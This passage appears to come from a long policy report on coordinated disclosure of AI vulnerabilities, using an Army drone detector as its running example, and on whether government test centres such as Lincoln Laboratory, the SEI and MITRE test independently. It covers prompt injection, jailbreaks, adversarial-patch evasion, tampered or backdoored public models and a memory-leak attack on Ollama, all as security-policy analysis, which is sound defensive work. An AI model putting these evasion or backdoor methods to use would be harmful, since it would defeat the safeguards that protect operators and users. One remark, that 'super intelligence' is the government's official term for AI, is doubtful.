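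AISIRT mainly coordinates and does research, and is not a standing red team for weapons. McIlvenny and Touhill recommend red-team attacks throughout development, and SEI researchers wrote much of the paper on AI red teaming discussed earlier. But the Army office would have to commission an attack on its drone as a separate task. The team's tools for finding AI flaws come closest to such a service, but in 2024 its leaders said adequate tools for this did not yet exist.

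### The public caseload

CERT/CC's public database lists the vulnerability notes it has published. It leaves out reports received, incidents handled and cases closed without a note, so an office that wants AISIRT's full caseload has to ask the SEI. Soon after the launch, Touhill said all the AI reports the CERT had received were still under embargo.

The table shows what kinds of cases are published as notes, with examples from CERT/CC's lists for early 2025 and September 2026, along with the Ollama case described below.

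| First published | Product | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| February 11, 2025 | PandasAI | Prompt injection can make it run an attacker's code |
| April 3, 2025 | PyTorch Lightning | Unsafe handling of saved data |
| April 25, 2025 | Several chatbot services | Two ways around safety rules |
| April 22, 2026 | Ollama | Leak of server memory |
| September 1, 2026 | Hugging Face Transformers | Saves outside code to disk before checking for consent |
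| September 11, 2026 | ExLlamaV3 | Attacker can make it stop working |
| September 16, 2026 | Sentry Seer | Runs an attacker's input with high privileges |
| September 23, 2026 | Kotaemon | Weak checks on who may use a shared chat |

Most of these are flaws in the software around a model. Only the chatbot note is purely about how models handle their inputs, and none of the eight concerns a camera, radar or weapon.

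The CERT/CC notes also cover only a small part of the AI vulnerabilities reported. Trend Micro's *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* counts 2,130 AI-related CVE entries in 2025, or about 178 a month, while the table lists four CERT/CC notes for September 2026. Trend Micro sells security products, and its count depends on what it classes as AI-related. The report also puts AI at 4.42 percent of all CVE entries in 2025.

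### One report, from intake to public note

Ollama is a free program for running language models on the user's own computers. A military unit might use it to summarize documents without sending them to an outside company. CERT/CC's note *Ollama GGUF Quantization Remote Memory Leak* (VU#518910, published April 22, 2026) describes a flaw in the part of the program that shrinks a model by storing its numbers less precisely. An attacker who can upload a model to an Ollama server may be able to read and copy data from the server's memory.

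A report like this goes through six steps:

1. **Intake.** The finder fills in a form on the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), CERT/CC's online platform. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and counted 13 required questions on CERT/CC's form and up to 29 in all. CERT/CC lets reporters remain anonymous, as only three of the 12 systems do. It also asks whether the finder has published the flaw or plans to, which affects how fast everyone must move. Of the other systems, only Google's asks this.
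2. **Checking.** Staff decide whether the flaw is real and serious enough to need coordination. For Ollama, a tester could upload a specially made model to a spare server and see whether the server returned data from its memory.
3. **Finding vendors.** CERT/CC contacts the maker of the product and any other company that may have the same flaw, such as one that ships Ollama inside its own product. VINCE gives the vendors, the finder and CERT/CC a private place to discuss the case.
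4. **Waiting.** CERT/CC's policy is normally to publish 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a fix exists. It can change the date, for example if attackers are already using the flaw. If the Ollama case ran for exactly 45 days, the report arrived around March 8.
5. **Numbering.** The flaw gets a CVE number, so that different companies' warnings about it can be matched. CERT/CC can issue these numbers itself, as can more than 530 other organizations. (MITRE runs the CVE program, and the next section covers who pays for it.)
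6. **Publication.** CERT/CC publishes the note and a machine-readable version, which security software can compare with a list of the products an organization uses.

The note is useful only to an office that knows what software it runs. If a contractor put Ollama inside the drone's ground station without telling the Army, nobody there would connect the warning with the drone. The contract should therefore require a list of software components as well as the name of the original model. Once the office finds a match, it has to judge its exposure. An isolated ground station is safer from the Ollama flaw than a server on the internet, but anyone who can upload models to it could still try the attack.

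### Does AI need its own process?

McIlvenny and Touhill's first lesson from running the team was that AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities. They concluded that existing processes are mature and should evolve to support AI. CERT/CC had already made a similar adjustment with its *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response*, which began as a list of difficulties with internet-connected devices. CERT/CC staff later recognized that many of those difficulties also apply to AI.

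Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, think that applying existing methods to AI security is "doomed to fail". They want an independent body to oversee reports of AI security incidents. Lohn and Hoffman (2022), in *Securing AI*, had already called for changes to traditional disclosure.

The disagreement resembles the one over AI red teaming, and the answer again depends on the flaw. The old process suits Ollama's memory leak better than a detector's weakness to a printed tarpaulin. CERT/CC's published notes mostly support the SEI's view, but that may be because flaws in learned behavior seldom result in a note.

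### Flaws without a patch

Publishing after 45 days works well when users can install a fix. If there is no fix, publication may give attackers a working method while users can do little. Some vendors say they cannot repair certain weaknesses. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examines the disclosure policies of 264 AI companies. Google says in its policy on jailbreaks that fully preventing them may be infeasible. OpenAI excluded some problems because they "cannot be fixed directly".

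For the drone, the office could publish a note warning that detectors of a certain type miss vehicles under patterned covers and recommending a second sensor, without describing the pattern. Users could then protect themselves before the manufacturer retrained the model. Even this would give an enemy a hint, so the office should weigh how many other users need the warning against how hard the weakness is to find.

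Retraining may also protect a model against the reported pattern but leave others that work just as well. A tester can check a software patch by repeating the attack, but a retrained model needs a second test with new attacks. The manufacturer and the center should agree on that second test before they close the case.

Checking the original report is harder too, because a language model may give different answers to the same prompt. Five vendors in Piao and colleagues' study rejected AI reports that nobody could reproduce consistently. If an attack works on 3 percent of attempts, someone who tries it 20 times has a 54 percent chance of never seeing it work (0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54). A report on such a flaw should include the number of attempts, the number of successes and the exact version of the model, because without these a vendor can honestly reply that it found nothing.

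Vendors also decide how quickly to act. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave writes about FAR.AI, his nonprofit, which tests models for many leading developers. He says the developers listen to its findings but dispute their severity, set their own timetable for safeguards and do not promise to act. FAR.AI would benefit from stronger rules for outside testers. But if a tester with good contacts gets this response, one without them is unlikely to get a better one.

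### One weakness, many products

The CVE system gives a number to a flaw in a particular product. Bieringer and colleagues point out that attacks on AI generally do not depend on a particular model, so an evasion attack may work against any model that takes inputs. They distinguish a weakness, a type of fault, from a vulnerability, a weakness that an attacker can exploit in an actual system. Giving a CVE number to every detector that an adversarial patch can fool would produce a long list without fixing the flaw.

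CERT/CC can still warn about several products at once. On April 25, 2025, it published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*, a note about two methods that worked on several companies' chatbots, and revised it four days later. Without such a note, whoever found the methods would have had to contact each company separately, and Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors. The note was useful as a warning, but it did not itself make any of the models harder to manipulate.

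Finding every affected vendor is harder when outsiders don't know which model a company's product uses. Researchers can inspect the vulnerable part of publicly available software, even when it is someone's intellectual property. But companies often keep their models and data secret, so outsiders cannot easily check whether a flaw in one model is also in another. Allen Householder of the SEI had already worked on cases with many vendors. *Designing Vultron* (Householder, 2022) sets out a protocol for coordinating them, but people cannot use it to contact vendors they haven't identified.

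One proposal would let organizations subscribe to warnings by subject. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) gives the example of Meta subscribing to reports about its model Llama 3.3. The Army office could do the same for the public model on which its contractor built the detector, provided the contract names that model.

The same arrangement would help if the office discovers that the contractor used a tampered copy of a public model. The office should keep the copy and record its cryptographic hash, a short code that identifies the exact file. It should then consult its own security staff, because a public report could alert the saboteur. If they agree to disclose, the office should report the copy to the website that hosts it, which can take it down, and to CERT/CC, which can look for other companies that built products on it. Removing the file does not protect anyone who has already downloaded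 it, but they can compare the hash with that of their own copy without seeing any military data.

### Flaws and intended behavior

A program that leaks its memory is plainly broken, but a chatbot that writes something offensive on request may have a security flaw, a safety problem or no problem. Piao and colleagues counted how often the companies' policies accepted or excluded each type of AI report. The table shows some of the results.

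| Type of report | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (theft) | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Adversarial examples (evasion) | 4 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Companies most readily accept reports of a clear security failure or a threat to their own property, such as model theft. Seven companies excluded some reports because the model was behaving as expected, and eight because the finder had not shown enough harm. The 80 percent acceptance rate for adversarial examples, the category that would include a fooled detector, is based on only five mentions in the policies of 264 companies.

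Some researchers want to replace "vulnerability" with a broader term, and *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposes "flaw". Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as conditions that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. A program office can use this definition because it controls the explicit policy. If the drone contract requires the detector to find 70 percent of trucks under a stated attack, a result of 50 percent is a flaw, and the manufacturer cannot call it expected behavior.

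### Vendors with nowhere to report

Of the 264 companies that Piao and colleagues studied, 96 (36 percent) had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities, and only 48 (18 percent) mentioned AI in their policies. Only 8 percent of companies that make AI models lacked a channel, compared with 68 percent of those that sell platforms for data science and machine learning. These platforms are often harder for outsiders to reach, which may explain part of the gap, but military contractors could use them to build models.

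The sample came from product lists by the research firm Gartner, so it represents commercial AI companies. A defense contractor reports flaws through its contract and may not need a public form. But if the drone's manufacturer bought its labeling software from a subcontractor with no channel for reporting flaws, testers who find one may not know whom to contact. CERT/CC can try to reach the company, and its policy allows it to publish the flaw even if the company does not answer.

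Outside testers also face legal risk. Among policies that mention AI, 67 percent offered researchers some protection from legal action, compared with 18 percent of other policies. The rules of engagement protect a center that tests the drone under a government contract, and they should also cover any subcontractor's software that the testers may touch.

### FLARE-AI

Flaw Reporting for AI (FLARE-AI), a free website announced in July 2026, lets people report a flaw to several organizations with one form. McIlvenny and SEI engineer Greg Strom advised the project and co-wrote its paper with others. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, Strom connected FLARE-AI to VINCE. CERT/CC and AISIRT staff review the reports that arrive this way and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the companies involved.

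The form starts by asking whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The site does not take reports of such material but explains where to send them. For other flaws, the answers determine the later questions. Only six questions are required, but a reporter can answer up to 30. FLARE-AI then produces a machine-readable report and suggests recipients, including AI developers, government agencies and incident databases. The reporter chooses who receives the report, or can download it without sending it to anyone.

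FLARE-AI's makers designed it after consulting 49 experts from 32 organizations. Security researchers among them tested early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found. Many AI researchers had not known they could report flaws to OpenAI or Anthropic, and even fewer knew about CERT/CC. FLARE-AI should therefore bring CERT/CC reports it would otherwise not receive.

The site does not help with missing patches, and a company can still reject a report as expected behavior. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the site leads to more reports or faster repairs. They leave for future work the flaws that spread through shared training data or further training of a public model, but these flaws matter most to an office whose contractor started from a public model.

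More reports could also mean longer waits. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported that the vulnerability team at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US civilian cyber defense agency, was handling 360 to 400 cases at a time, a clear increase from a year earlier. If FLARE-AI makes reporting easier but no staff are added to check the reports, serious cases may wait in a queue with trivial ones. FLARE-AI's early questions and standard format should help staff sort the reports, but staff still have to reproduce each flaw.

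### Findings from classified tests

Nobody may put a classified finding into VINCE or FLARE-AI, even to get the flaw fixed. The manufacturer can receive it through the contract if its staff have the right clearances. But many flaws found in a classified test are not themselves secret. For example, testers might get into the drone's ground station through a bug in a public software library. The bug affects everyone who uses the library, but the drone's use of it may be classified. The office could ask its classification authority to release the details of the bug without revealing that the drone uses the library.

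The source of a report can reveal information, because an Army tester who reports a bug in an obscure library suggests that the Army uses it. Reporting anonymously reduces this risk. The program office may not get to decide whether to report a flaw, since the government has a procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to disclose a newly found flaw or keep it for intelligence or military use.

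Before the test, the rules of engagement should name the person who decides whether a finding can leave the classified system and set a deadline for the decision. They should also require the testers to write up flaws in public components separately from flaws in the drone. Otherwise an ordinary software bug could stay secret because its write-up includes a single sentence about the drone's performance, and the company that could fix the bug would never hear of it. An office that wants standard reports could run FLARE-AI's open-source code on its own classified network, as long as it removes the connections to outside recipients.

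For a classified weakness in the model itself, the nearest counterpart to CERT/CC may be the National Security Agency's *Super Intelligence Security Center*, which promotes the secure use of AI in national security systems and by defense contractors. "Super intelligence" is now the government's official term for AI. The Army office could ask the center whether it will warn other programs that use the same model.

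### Telling allied users

An allied army that flies the same drone can read a public vulnerability note when everyone else does, but it receives a classified finding only if the US government approves the release and someone sends it. CISA's arrangements for sharing information about AI flaws include international partners, but sharing is voluntary, and CISA's *JCDC AI Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) focuses on critical infrastructure. CPO Magazine describes guidance on disclosure programs that CISA and the NSA issued with Japanese and Dutch agencies. The guidance advises organizations to publish machine-readable notices that anyone can read, which does not help with a weakness that has to stay secret.

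The office should therefore name the person responsible in the agreement under which the ally receives the drone. That person needs authority to send at least a short warning, such as "do not rely on the detector for vehicles with patterned covers", before the full report clears review. The agreement should also require the ally to report failures to the Americans, since an ally that flies the drone in different terrain may see failures that they have not.

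### What response work adds to testing

A test shows only what happened when one team tried certain attacks. Reports from users can reveal attacks that nobody thought to test, failures that appear only when products work together, and how long a manufacturer takes to repair a flaw. They also provide evidence for the likelihood scores in the threat plan. If reports show that attackers usually steal passwords to AI systems and rarely alter images, an office can shift money to protecting the ground station. However, criminals' attacks on companies are weak evidence of how an enemy army would attack a drone.

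People can report only the failures they notice. A company may notice that a chatbot has leaked its data, but an operator who never sees a hidden truck won't know to report it. A response team is therefore likely to miss successful evasion attacks, the attacks the Army office most wants to know about. The office can catch some of them by comparing the drone's detections with other sources, such as a ground patrol that saw trucks on the road.

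To investigate afterward, the office needs the original images, the model version and the software settings from that flight. Without them, investigators may be unable to recreate the failure, which is the problem Touhill described, and they could not tell whether a printed pattern, haze or a software bug caused it.

Ordinary recovery procedures can also fail. *Defending AI Systems*, from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, contrasts AI incidents with a typical data breach, in which staff isolate the affected computers, study the logs, patch the flaw and restore from backup. If the drone's detector has a backdoor, the backup probably has it too. The office should keep an older detector, built from a different original model, that it can load while investigators work on the suspect one.

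## Judging whether the testers were independent

After a center attacks the drone's detector, the Army office has to decide how far to trust the report. Skilled testers can produce a misleading result if someone else narrows the question, supplies the data or holds back the failures. Three episodes show how this can happen: a missile-defense review in which Lincoln Laboratory took part, the SEI's research on an anonymity network, and recent trouble over MITRE's contracts and product tests. None involved a test of military AI, but the centers work under the same sponsors and similar rules when they do test it.

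### Four kinds of independence

A tester can be independent of the drone's manufacturer but still depend on the Army office that bought the drone. The table separates four kinds of independence.

| Independence from | How pressure could work | The center's protection |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor | The vendor offers future work or supplies only favorable data | The center sells no products, and an FFRDC may not compete with industry |
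| The program office | The office narrows the task, disputes the draft or takes its next job elsewhere | The primary sponsor, not the office, holds the long-term agreement |
| The sponsor | The sponsor declines to renew the agreement | An agreement lasts up to five years, and a replacement is hard to find |
| Anyone who could block publication | A government office withholds approval or classifies the result | Very little, unless auditors or members of Congress ask for the report |

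The Army office gets the report whether or not anyone publishes it, so freedom to publish matters more to allied users, members of Congress, and scientists who might find a mistake. The office also has good reasons to keep its drone's weaknesses secret, so a missing publication is not evidence of bias. But a security reviewer protecting a secret and a manager avoiding embarrassment can both answer "not approved for release", and outsiders cannot tell which reason is behind it.

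### The case that the centers are independent

A private firm that tests the drone may hope to sell the Army a rival detector or win work from the manufacturer next year. The centers have no detector to sell, and the regulations require FFRDCs to avoid conflicts of interest and disclose their affairs to their sponsors. In its newsletter *Activating the National Vision for Science* (2026), MITRE describes itself as a nonprofit "without commercial conflicts of interest".

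Manufacturers and government offices can also show a center information they would not show a competitor. A tester who has the model's parameters, the classified camouflage data and the original flight images can check directly how the detector works. Outside critics often have only some of this information and make mistakes as a result.

Long-term agreements also help testers stay independent. According to GAO's *Missile Defense* (2002), the government signs them with FFRDCs partly to preserve the centers' objectivity and independence. The Army office cannot end Lincoln's agreement because it dislikes a finding. The sponsor would also struggle to replace a center, which makes it easier for the center to report findings that a customer dislikes. The SEI's customers, for example, saw no feasible alternative to it.

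### The case that they are not

Freedom from commercial interests does little to protect a center from government influence. Lincoln gets nearly all its money from the Defense Department. Its sponsor there, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, also sponsors the SEI and MITRE's defense center. Emil Michael, who holds the post, is also the Pentagon's chief technology officer, according to DefenseScoop. So the official who decides on the centers' agreements is also responsible for getting new technology to the troops, and a test that delays a popular AI system makes that harder.

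Sponsors' reviews before renewal can also weaken a center's independence, though less obviously. GAO found in 2022 that some of these reviews relied heavily on feedback from the center's customers, which are program offices, including some whose systems the center has tested. An Army office that cannot dismiss the center can still give it a poor review. The expert panel that reviewed Lincoln is a better check because its members do not buy tests.

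The centers also test things they helped make. Lincoln's missile simulator can supply both the training data and the test data for a classifier, and MITRE assessed a hospital robot that ran MITRE's own software. APL's core competencies for the Navy include combat systems and the testing of strategic systems. Long experience with a system makes testers faster and better informed, but it also gives them a reason to defend their earlier decisions.

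MITRE's chief executive, Mark Peters, writes in its newsletter that independent testing makes it possible to adopt AI on a large scale. The same newsletter promotes two AI centers, run with NIST, that are meant to help industry adopt AI quickly. Peters may well be right about testing, but an organization that the government pays both to spread AI and to test it has more reason to find fixable problems than to conclude that an office should not use a system at all.

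### The 1998 review of missile-defense software

In June 1997 the Pentagon launched an experimental infrared sensor into space to look at a mock warhead and nine decoys. Boeing was responsible for the sensor, and its subcontractor TRW had written software to pick out the warhead. After the flight, the companies ran the software on the recorded data and reported that it had succeeded.

Nira Schwartz, an engineer at TRW, told the company in 1996 that a planned addition to the software did not work. TRW fired her. She sued under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue for fraud on the government's behalf, and later added the flight-test reports to her case. To decide whether to join the suit, the Justice Department asked the Pentagon's criminal investigators to examine her allegations.

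Nichols Research, a company that helped the missile-defense office oversee Boeing, had already judged that the software met its requirements in nearly all simulated cases. The criminal investigator doubted that Nichols could be objective and asked for an independent panel. The missile-defense office turned to the Phase One Engineering Team, a standing group that draws its scientists from FFRDCs. The group's director chose five people: two from Lincoln Laboratory, two from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and one from the Aerospace Corporation.

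The five reported in January 1999 that the software was well designed and worked properly, although it could fail if the real targets did not closely match the expected signals. In March the Justice Department decided not to join the suit, relying mainly on the reports by Nichols and the FFRDC team.

GAO then examined the review at the request of two members of Congress. It found that the team had used target signals that Boeing and TRW had already extracted, rather than processing the sensor's raw data itself, and had built its reference data from 200 of TRW's 1,000 simulations. GAO concluded that the team had therefore neither proved nor disproved TRW's claim. A team member replied that Schwartz had never accused the companies of tampering with the raw data. That reply answers her charges, but it does not show a buyer whether the software works. GAO did not rerun the analysis either, because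 it lacked the engineers and computers.

GAO also asked how the missile-defense office had ensured the panel's independence. The office had relied on the FFRDCs' legal duties and sponsoring agreements. Officials of the National Academy of Sciences and the American Physical Society told GAO that a panel on a contested question should include critics as well as supporters, and they called the team "insiders" who were unlikely to be very critical of the program. The official who had requested the review said he wanted people who already understood the subject and could finish quickly. He had planned on one to two months, but the work took about eight. The Academy and Society officials admitted that their method would probably have taken longer and might have cost more.

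#### Postol's charges and the blocked inquiry

Theodore Postol, an MIT professor and prominent critic of missile defense, told the White House in 2000 that the companies had misrepresented the flight test. In 2001 he told MIT's president that the FFRDC team's report was fraudulent. At first he accused the laboratory's managers and MIT, but not the two Lincoln scientists personally. In a letter in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2008), he still maintained that Lincoln managers had been substantially involved in the study and that their involvement was scientific fraud.

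MIT appointed one of its professors, Edward Crawley, to decide whether the charges deserved a full investigation. *Report to the Provost* (2006), by Canizares, Dinneen and colleagues, a committee of MIT officials and professors, gives the best account of what happened next. Crawley's first draft advised against an investigation, but he removed that conclusion after Postol responded. His final report, in November 2002, listed six unresolved questions, and MIT chose outside experts with security clearances to answer them.

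In May 2003 the Missile Defense Agency, the successor to the organization that had commissioned the review, refused to let those experts see any classified documents. It argued that their work was not "essential" to a classified program, and that GAO and the FBI had already ruled out misconduct. MIT replied that neither had addressed Crawley's six questions. The agency also classified Crawley's report and told MIT to collect every copy. A new investigation began 33 months after the refusal.

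MIT had a reason to blame the government for the delay, since Postol was blaming MIT. But the Pentagon's own investigator, Godfrey (2007), found in *Investigation of Alleged Research Misconduct by Lincoln Laboratory Members* that the Defense Department had failed to start an investigation within a reasonable time, as federal rules required, despite MIT's repeated requests.

#### How the case ended

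Brendan Godfrey directed the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, and according to GAO, the Air Force was then Lincoln's sponsor. To reassure people about this connection, MIT asked the department to add an outside adviser. It chose Norman Augustine, a former chairman of Lockheed Martin and former member of MIT's governing board. Augustine disclosed his past ties to organizations in the case, and Pentagon lawyers decided they did not disqualify him. He and Godfrey had access to the classified record and interviewed nearly 50 people.

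Godfrey cleared the Lincoln scientists and their managers of misconduct. The federal definition of research misconduct covers fabrication, falsification and plagiarism that a researcher commits intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and excludes honest error. The Under Secretary responsible for acquisition accepted the findings. MIT's provost also accepted them and determined that neither scientist had committed academic misconduct, according to MIT News' *Department of Defense report finds no basis for research misconduct charges*.

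Several of Godfrey's findings concern the quality of the review, which is what a buyer would care about:

- The sensor had not cooled to its planned temperature, and its power supply was noisy. The team's report mentioned neither fault. Godfrey wrote that it should have discussed them, but accepted that the report was for about ten people and that those who had worked on the flight test knew about the faults.
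- The team analyzed 17 seconds of data. Godfrey's own analysis found about 7 more useful seconds. The software still chose the warhead during that time, but it gave one decoy a sharply rising probability near the end.
- Godfrey called the sentence saying that the software worked properly "generous", given the concerns elsewhere in the report. He noted that the very next paragraphs listed its weaknesses.
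- The team accepted TRW's explanation for a change in its reference data. Only repeating the simulations could have confirmed it, and the missile-defense office had not asked for that.

The head of the missile-defense organization wrote in 1998 that he had defined the review narrowly "to provide confidence" to the program manager that the software would perform as required. Godfrey thought the task might have been too narrow but treated it as a management decision. He read the rules to mean that scientists who competently answer a narrow question have done nothing wrong. The missile-defense office could still use their answer as if it covered more than they had been asked.

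Postol told *The Tech* that the investigation had confirmed all his allegations and then declined to call them misconduct. In *Lincoln Lab Not Guilty of Fraud, DoD Says* (2007), he also objected that the government pays MIT "handsomely" to run Lincoln and that overseeing the laboratory is part of the job. That is a fair complaint about MIT's position. MIT could not inspect its own employees' classified work without permission from the agency that had ordered it.

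Postol was wrong on at least one technical point, however. He had said that the flight data contained no dominant frequency, which would have made part of the team's analysis impossible, but Godfrey's reviewers found one. It was hard to see in the charts Postol apparently had, and he had worked from an incomplete draft with passages blacked out. His mistake is good evidence for the centers' claim that access to secret data matters. It is also a warning, because the government controls that access and can deny it to anyone who wants to check.

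A GAO investigator later alleged that GAO had found evidence of misconduct and suppressed it. GAO's management denied the allegation.

The practical danger for the Army office is that the choice of time window can change the result. Suppose the drone's detector follows a truck for 17 seconds, then loses it for the last 7 as the drone turns. Testers who score only the first 17 seconds report 100 percent detection, while testers who score all 24 report 71 percent. Both numbers are correct, so the test plan should fix the scoring period before the flight, and the report should give a reason for any data it leaves out.

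### The SEI's research on Tor

Tor is a free network that hides its users' internet addresses by passing their traffic through a chain of volunteers' computers. *Why were CERT researchers attacking Tor?* (2014), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, reports that 115 new machines joined the network on January 30 of that year and began an attack that could identify people using hidden sites. The Tor Project, the nonprofit that maintains the software, discovered the machines and removed them on July 4.

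During those months, researchers at the SEI's CERT division offered the Black Hat security conference a talk on identifying Tor users. When the Tor Project asked for details, the researchers at first declined, but in late June they gave a few hints that helped the project find the attack. The organizers then withdrew the talk. Black Hat's *USA 2014* (2014) quotes lawyers for the SEI and Carnegie Mellon, who said that the university and the institute had not yet approved the material for public release. The lawyers gave no reason and did not mention the Defense Department.

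In *Order on Defendant's Motion to Compel* (2016), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington confirmed that the SEI had identified the internet address of Brian Farrell, whom prosecutors accused of helping to run the drug market Silk Road 2.0. The SEI was running computers on the Tor network at the time for research funded by the Defense Department. Law enforcement then subpoenaed the address from the SEI.

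The Tor Project's *Did the FBI Pay a University to Attack Tor Users?* (2015) had made a more serious charge, that the FBI paid for the attack. The court order does not support it. The order names the Defense Department as the funder and refers only to "law enforcement", not the FBI. Carnegie Mellon University's *Media Statement* (2015) says the university complies with lawful subpoenas and receives no funding for doing so. That denial covers handing over records, not the research. The order also mentions contracts and meetings between the SEI and the Justice Department. The judge was satisfied with what prosecutors had disclosed about them and refused to order further disclosure, so his ruling does not give their full content.

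Any university that held the same records would have had to obey the same subpoena. The SEI's problem was that it both attacked systems and ran CERT/CC, whose job is to get flaws fixed. CERT researchers knew of a flaw in Tor and, by Princeton CITP's account, withheld the details from Tor's maintainers, even after the fix. The security writer Bruce Schneier concluded in his blog post *Did Carnegie Mellon Attack Tor for the FBI?* (2015) that CERT/CC had lost its credibility as an honest broker.

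The episode matters for military tests because a center's sponsor may want a flaw left open while the center's other customers want it fixed. A company that reports a bug to the SEI has to trust that no one else in the government will exploit it. The Army office should likewise ask who else in the government could use what the testers collect. If the testers record video of real people and vehicles during the drone flights, the contract should say what they may keep, for how long, and which agencies may ask for it.

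### MITRE's contracts, CVE and product tests

In early 2025 the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) canceled contracts across the government. JoJack (2025), in *NoVa govcon firm Mitre to lay off 442 employees*, reported that MITRE had lost 11 contracts, worth $28.5 million by DOGE's count. On April 2 MITRE notified Virginia that it would cut 442 jobs in McLean by early June, out of a workforce of about 10,000.

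All 11 contracts came from civilian agencies, such as the Internal Revenue Service and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Reporters had also found many errors in DOGE's figures. Even if the $28.5 million total is right, it explains only part of the job cuts, because it would pay for about 75 people for a year at MITRE's 2021 defense rate of about $381,000 per staff-year. MITRE was probably also preparing for future losses. Nothing in JoJack's account suggests that the government was punishing MITRE for a finding. But a center that is losing money has a stronger reason to keep its remaining customers happy, which could bias its tests.

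#### The CVE contract

CISA pays MITRE to run the CVE program. On April 15, 2025, MITRE warned the program's board that the contract would expire the next day. At the last moment, CISA extended it for 11 months.

Congress and CISA have since tried to strengthen the CVE program. A proposal in June would write CISA's role into law through the annual defense bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program*). By August, officials were warning that rigid rules could keep the program from adapting (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*). In September, CISA published a plan to improve the quality of CVE data, but experts said it left problems with software identifiers unaddressed and gave no baseline figures for measuring progress (Starks, 2026, *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*).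 In November, CISA released a new framework for the program (O'Flaherty, 2026, *CISA's CVE program shake-up*).

A law would make another sudden lapse less likely but would tie the program more closely to one agency. Funding from software vendors would be worse in another way, because the program publishes flaws in their products. Joint funding from several governments or foundations would protect a service like CVE better than either arrangement. The Army office cannot arrange that for a single drone test, but it can commit the full cost at the start so that nobody can threaten the testers' budget halfway through.

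#### Vendors who leave

MITRE also tests commercial security products by imitating known hacking groups, in a program called ATT&CK Evaluations, which vendors join voluntarily. *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026) reports that 30 vendors entered the main test in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks publicly withdrew from the 2025 round. Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, said the team tries to make the test harder every year and admitted that it sometimes misjudges the balance.

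In February 2026 MITRE set up an advisory council to support the long-term future of the wider ATT&CK program. In September the British company SE Labs launched a rival test called PIVOT, which CrowdStrike, Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks, Sophos and Broadcom have joined. Analysts from the research firms Gartner and Forrester will check the test's evidence, and SE Labs expects to publish results in January 2027. Vendors will learn of gaps in their products before publication.

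Vendors may have left because the test was too hard, because it took too much staff time, or because they expected poor scores. The figures don't show which, but they do show that a vendor can influence a tester without paying it. A test that few vendors enter is of little use to buyers, so a tester who wants vendors back has a reason to make next year's test easier. The drone office can remove this pressure by making the manufacturer's cooperation a condition of the purchase.

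### Who receives a center's findings

A center delivers its report on the drone to the Army office that ordered it. The sponsor can also see it, and most reports go to the department's research archive. The manufacturer sees what the office chooses to pass on. None of these readers has a duty to tell Congress or the soldiers who will fly the drone about a bad result. The missile-defense review was meant for about a dozen people, according to Canizares and colleagues, and the most important readers were Justice Department lawyers, who had to rely on the scientists' judgment.

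In 1983, Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which can report bad news separately from the programs it oversees. The director oversees realistic testing of major weapons, advises the Defense Secretary and reports to Congress every year. Program managers do not control what the director writes. A center's findings can therefore reach people outside the program if DOT&E oversees the system and DOT&E's staff have time to read them.

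In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior executive, about half its previous size. The department said the change would remove redundant work and save more than $300 million a year. The director's legal duties did not change, so fewer people now have to oversee testing of the same weapons. AI systems make this harder, because each retraining can invalidate an earlier test result.

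DOT&E might never have overseen a small Army drone, so the office that bought it may be the only organization that both knows the test result and can act on it. The office can avoid this by naming a second recipient in the project description, such as the Army's own test command, and telling the center to send the final report to both on the same day.

As a last resort, GAO can examine a test years later if members of Congress ask, but it needs the agency's cooperation. In the missile-defense case, it requested key documents on September 14, 2000, and received them on January 9, 2001.

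### Six questions to ask about a test report

1. Who paid, and who could cut off the money? A center's general government funding is less worrying than payment from an office that needs a pass to keep its program alive.
2. Who chose the attacks and the scoring? If the program office did, the reader should compare the project description with the threat plan. The report should list the attacks that the testers proposed and the office refused.
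3. Who built the system, the data and the test tools? The missile-defense team had no stake in TRW, but it relied on TRW's simulations. A tester who must use the manufacturer's data should check a random sample against the raw recordings.
4. Who could stop publication, and on what grounds? A written refusal that cites a classification rule is easier to challenge than silence.
5. Who holds the raw data? Someone outside the program should be able to rerun the analysis. In a classified test, that could be another center whose staff have the right clearances.
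6. What happened to the bad news? The reader should ask for the first draft, the office's comments on it and any dissenting opinion, and then check whether weaknesses in the body of the report also appear in its summary.

The last question is often the quickest test. Godfrey found the missile-defense team's favorable sentence close to its list of weaknesses, so a careful reader would have seen both, but an official who read only the favorable sentence would have been misled.

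### Four published tests

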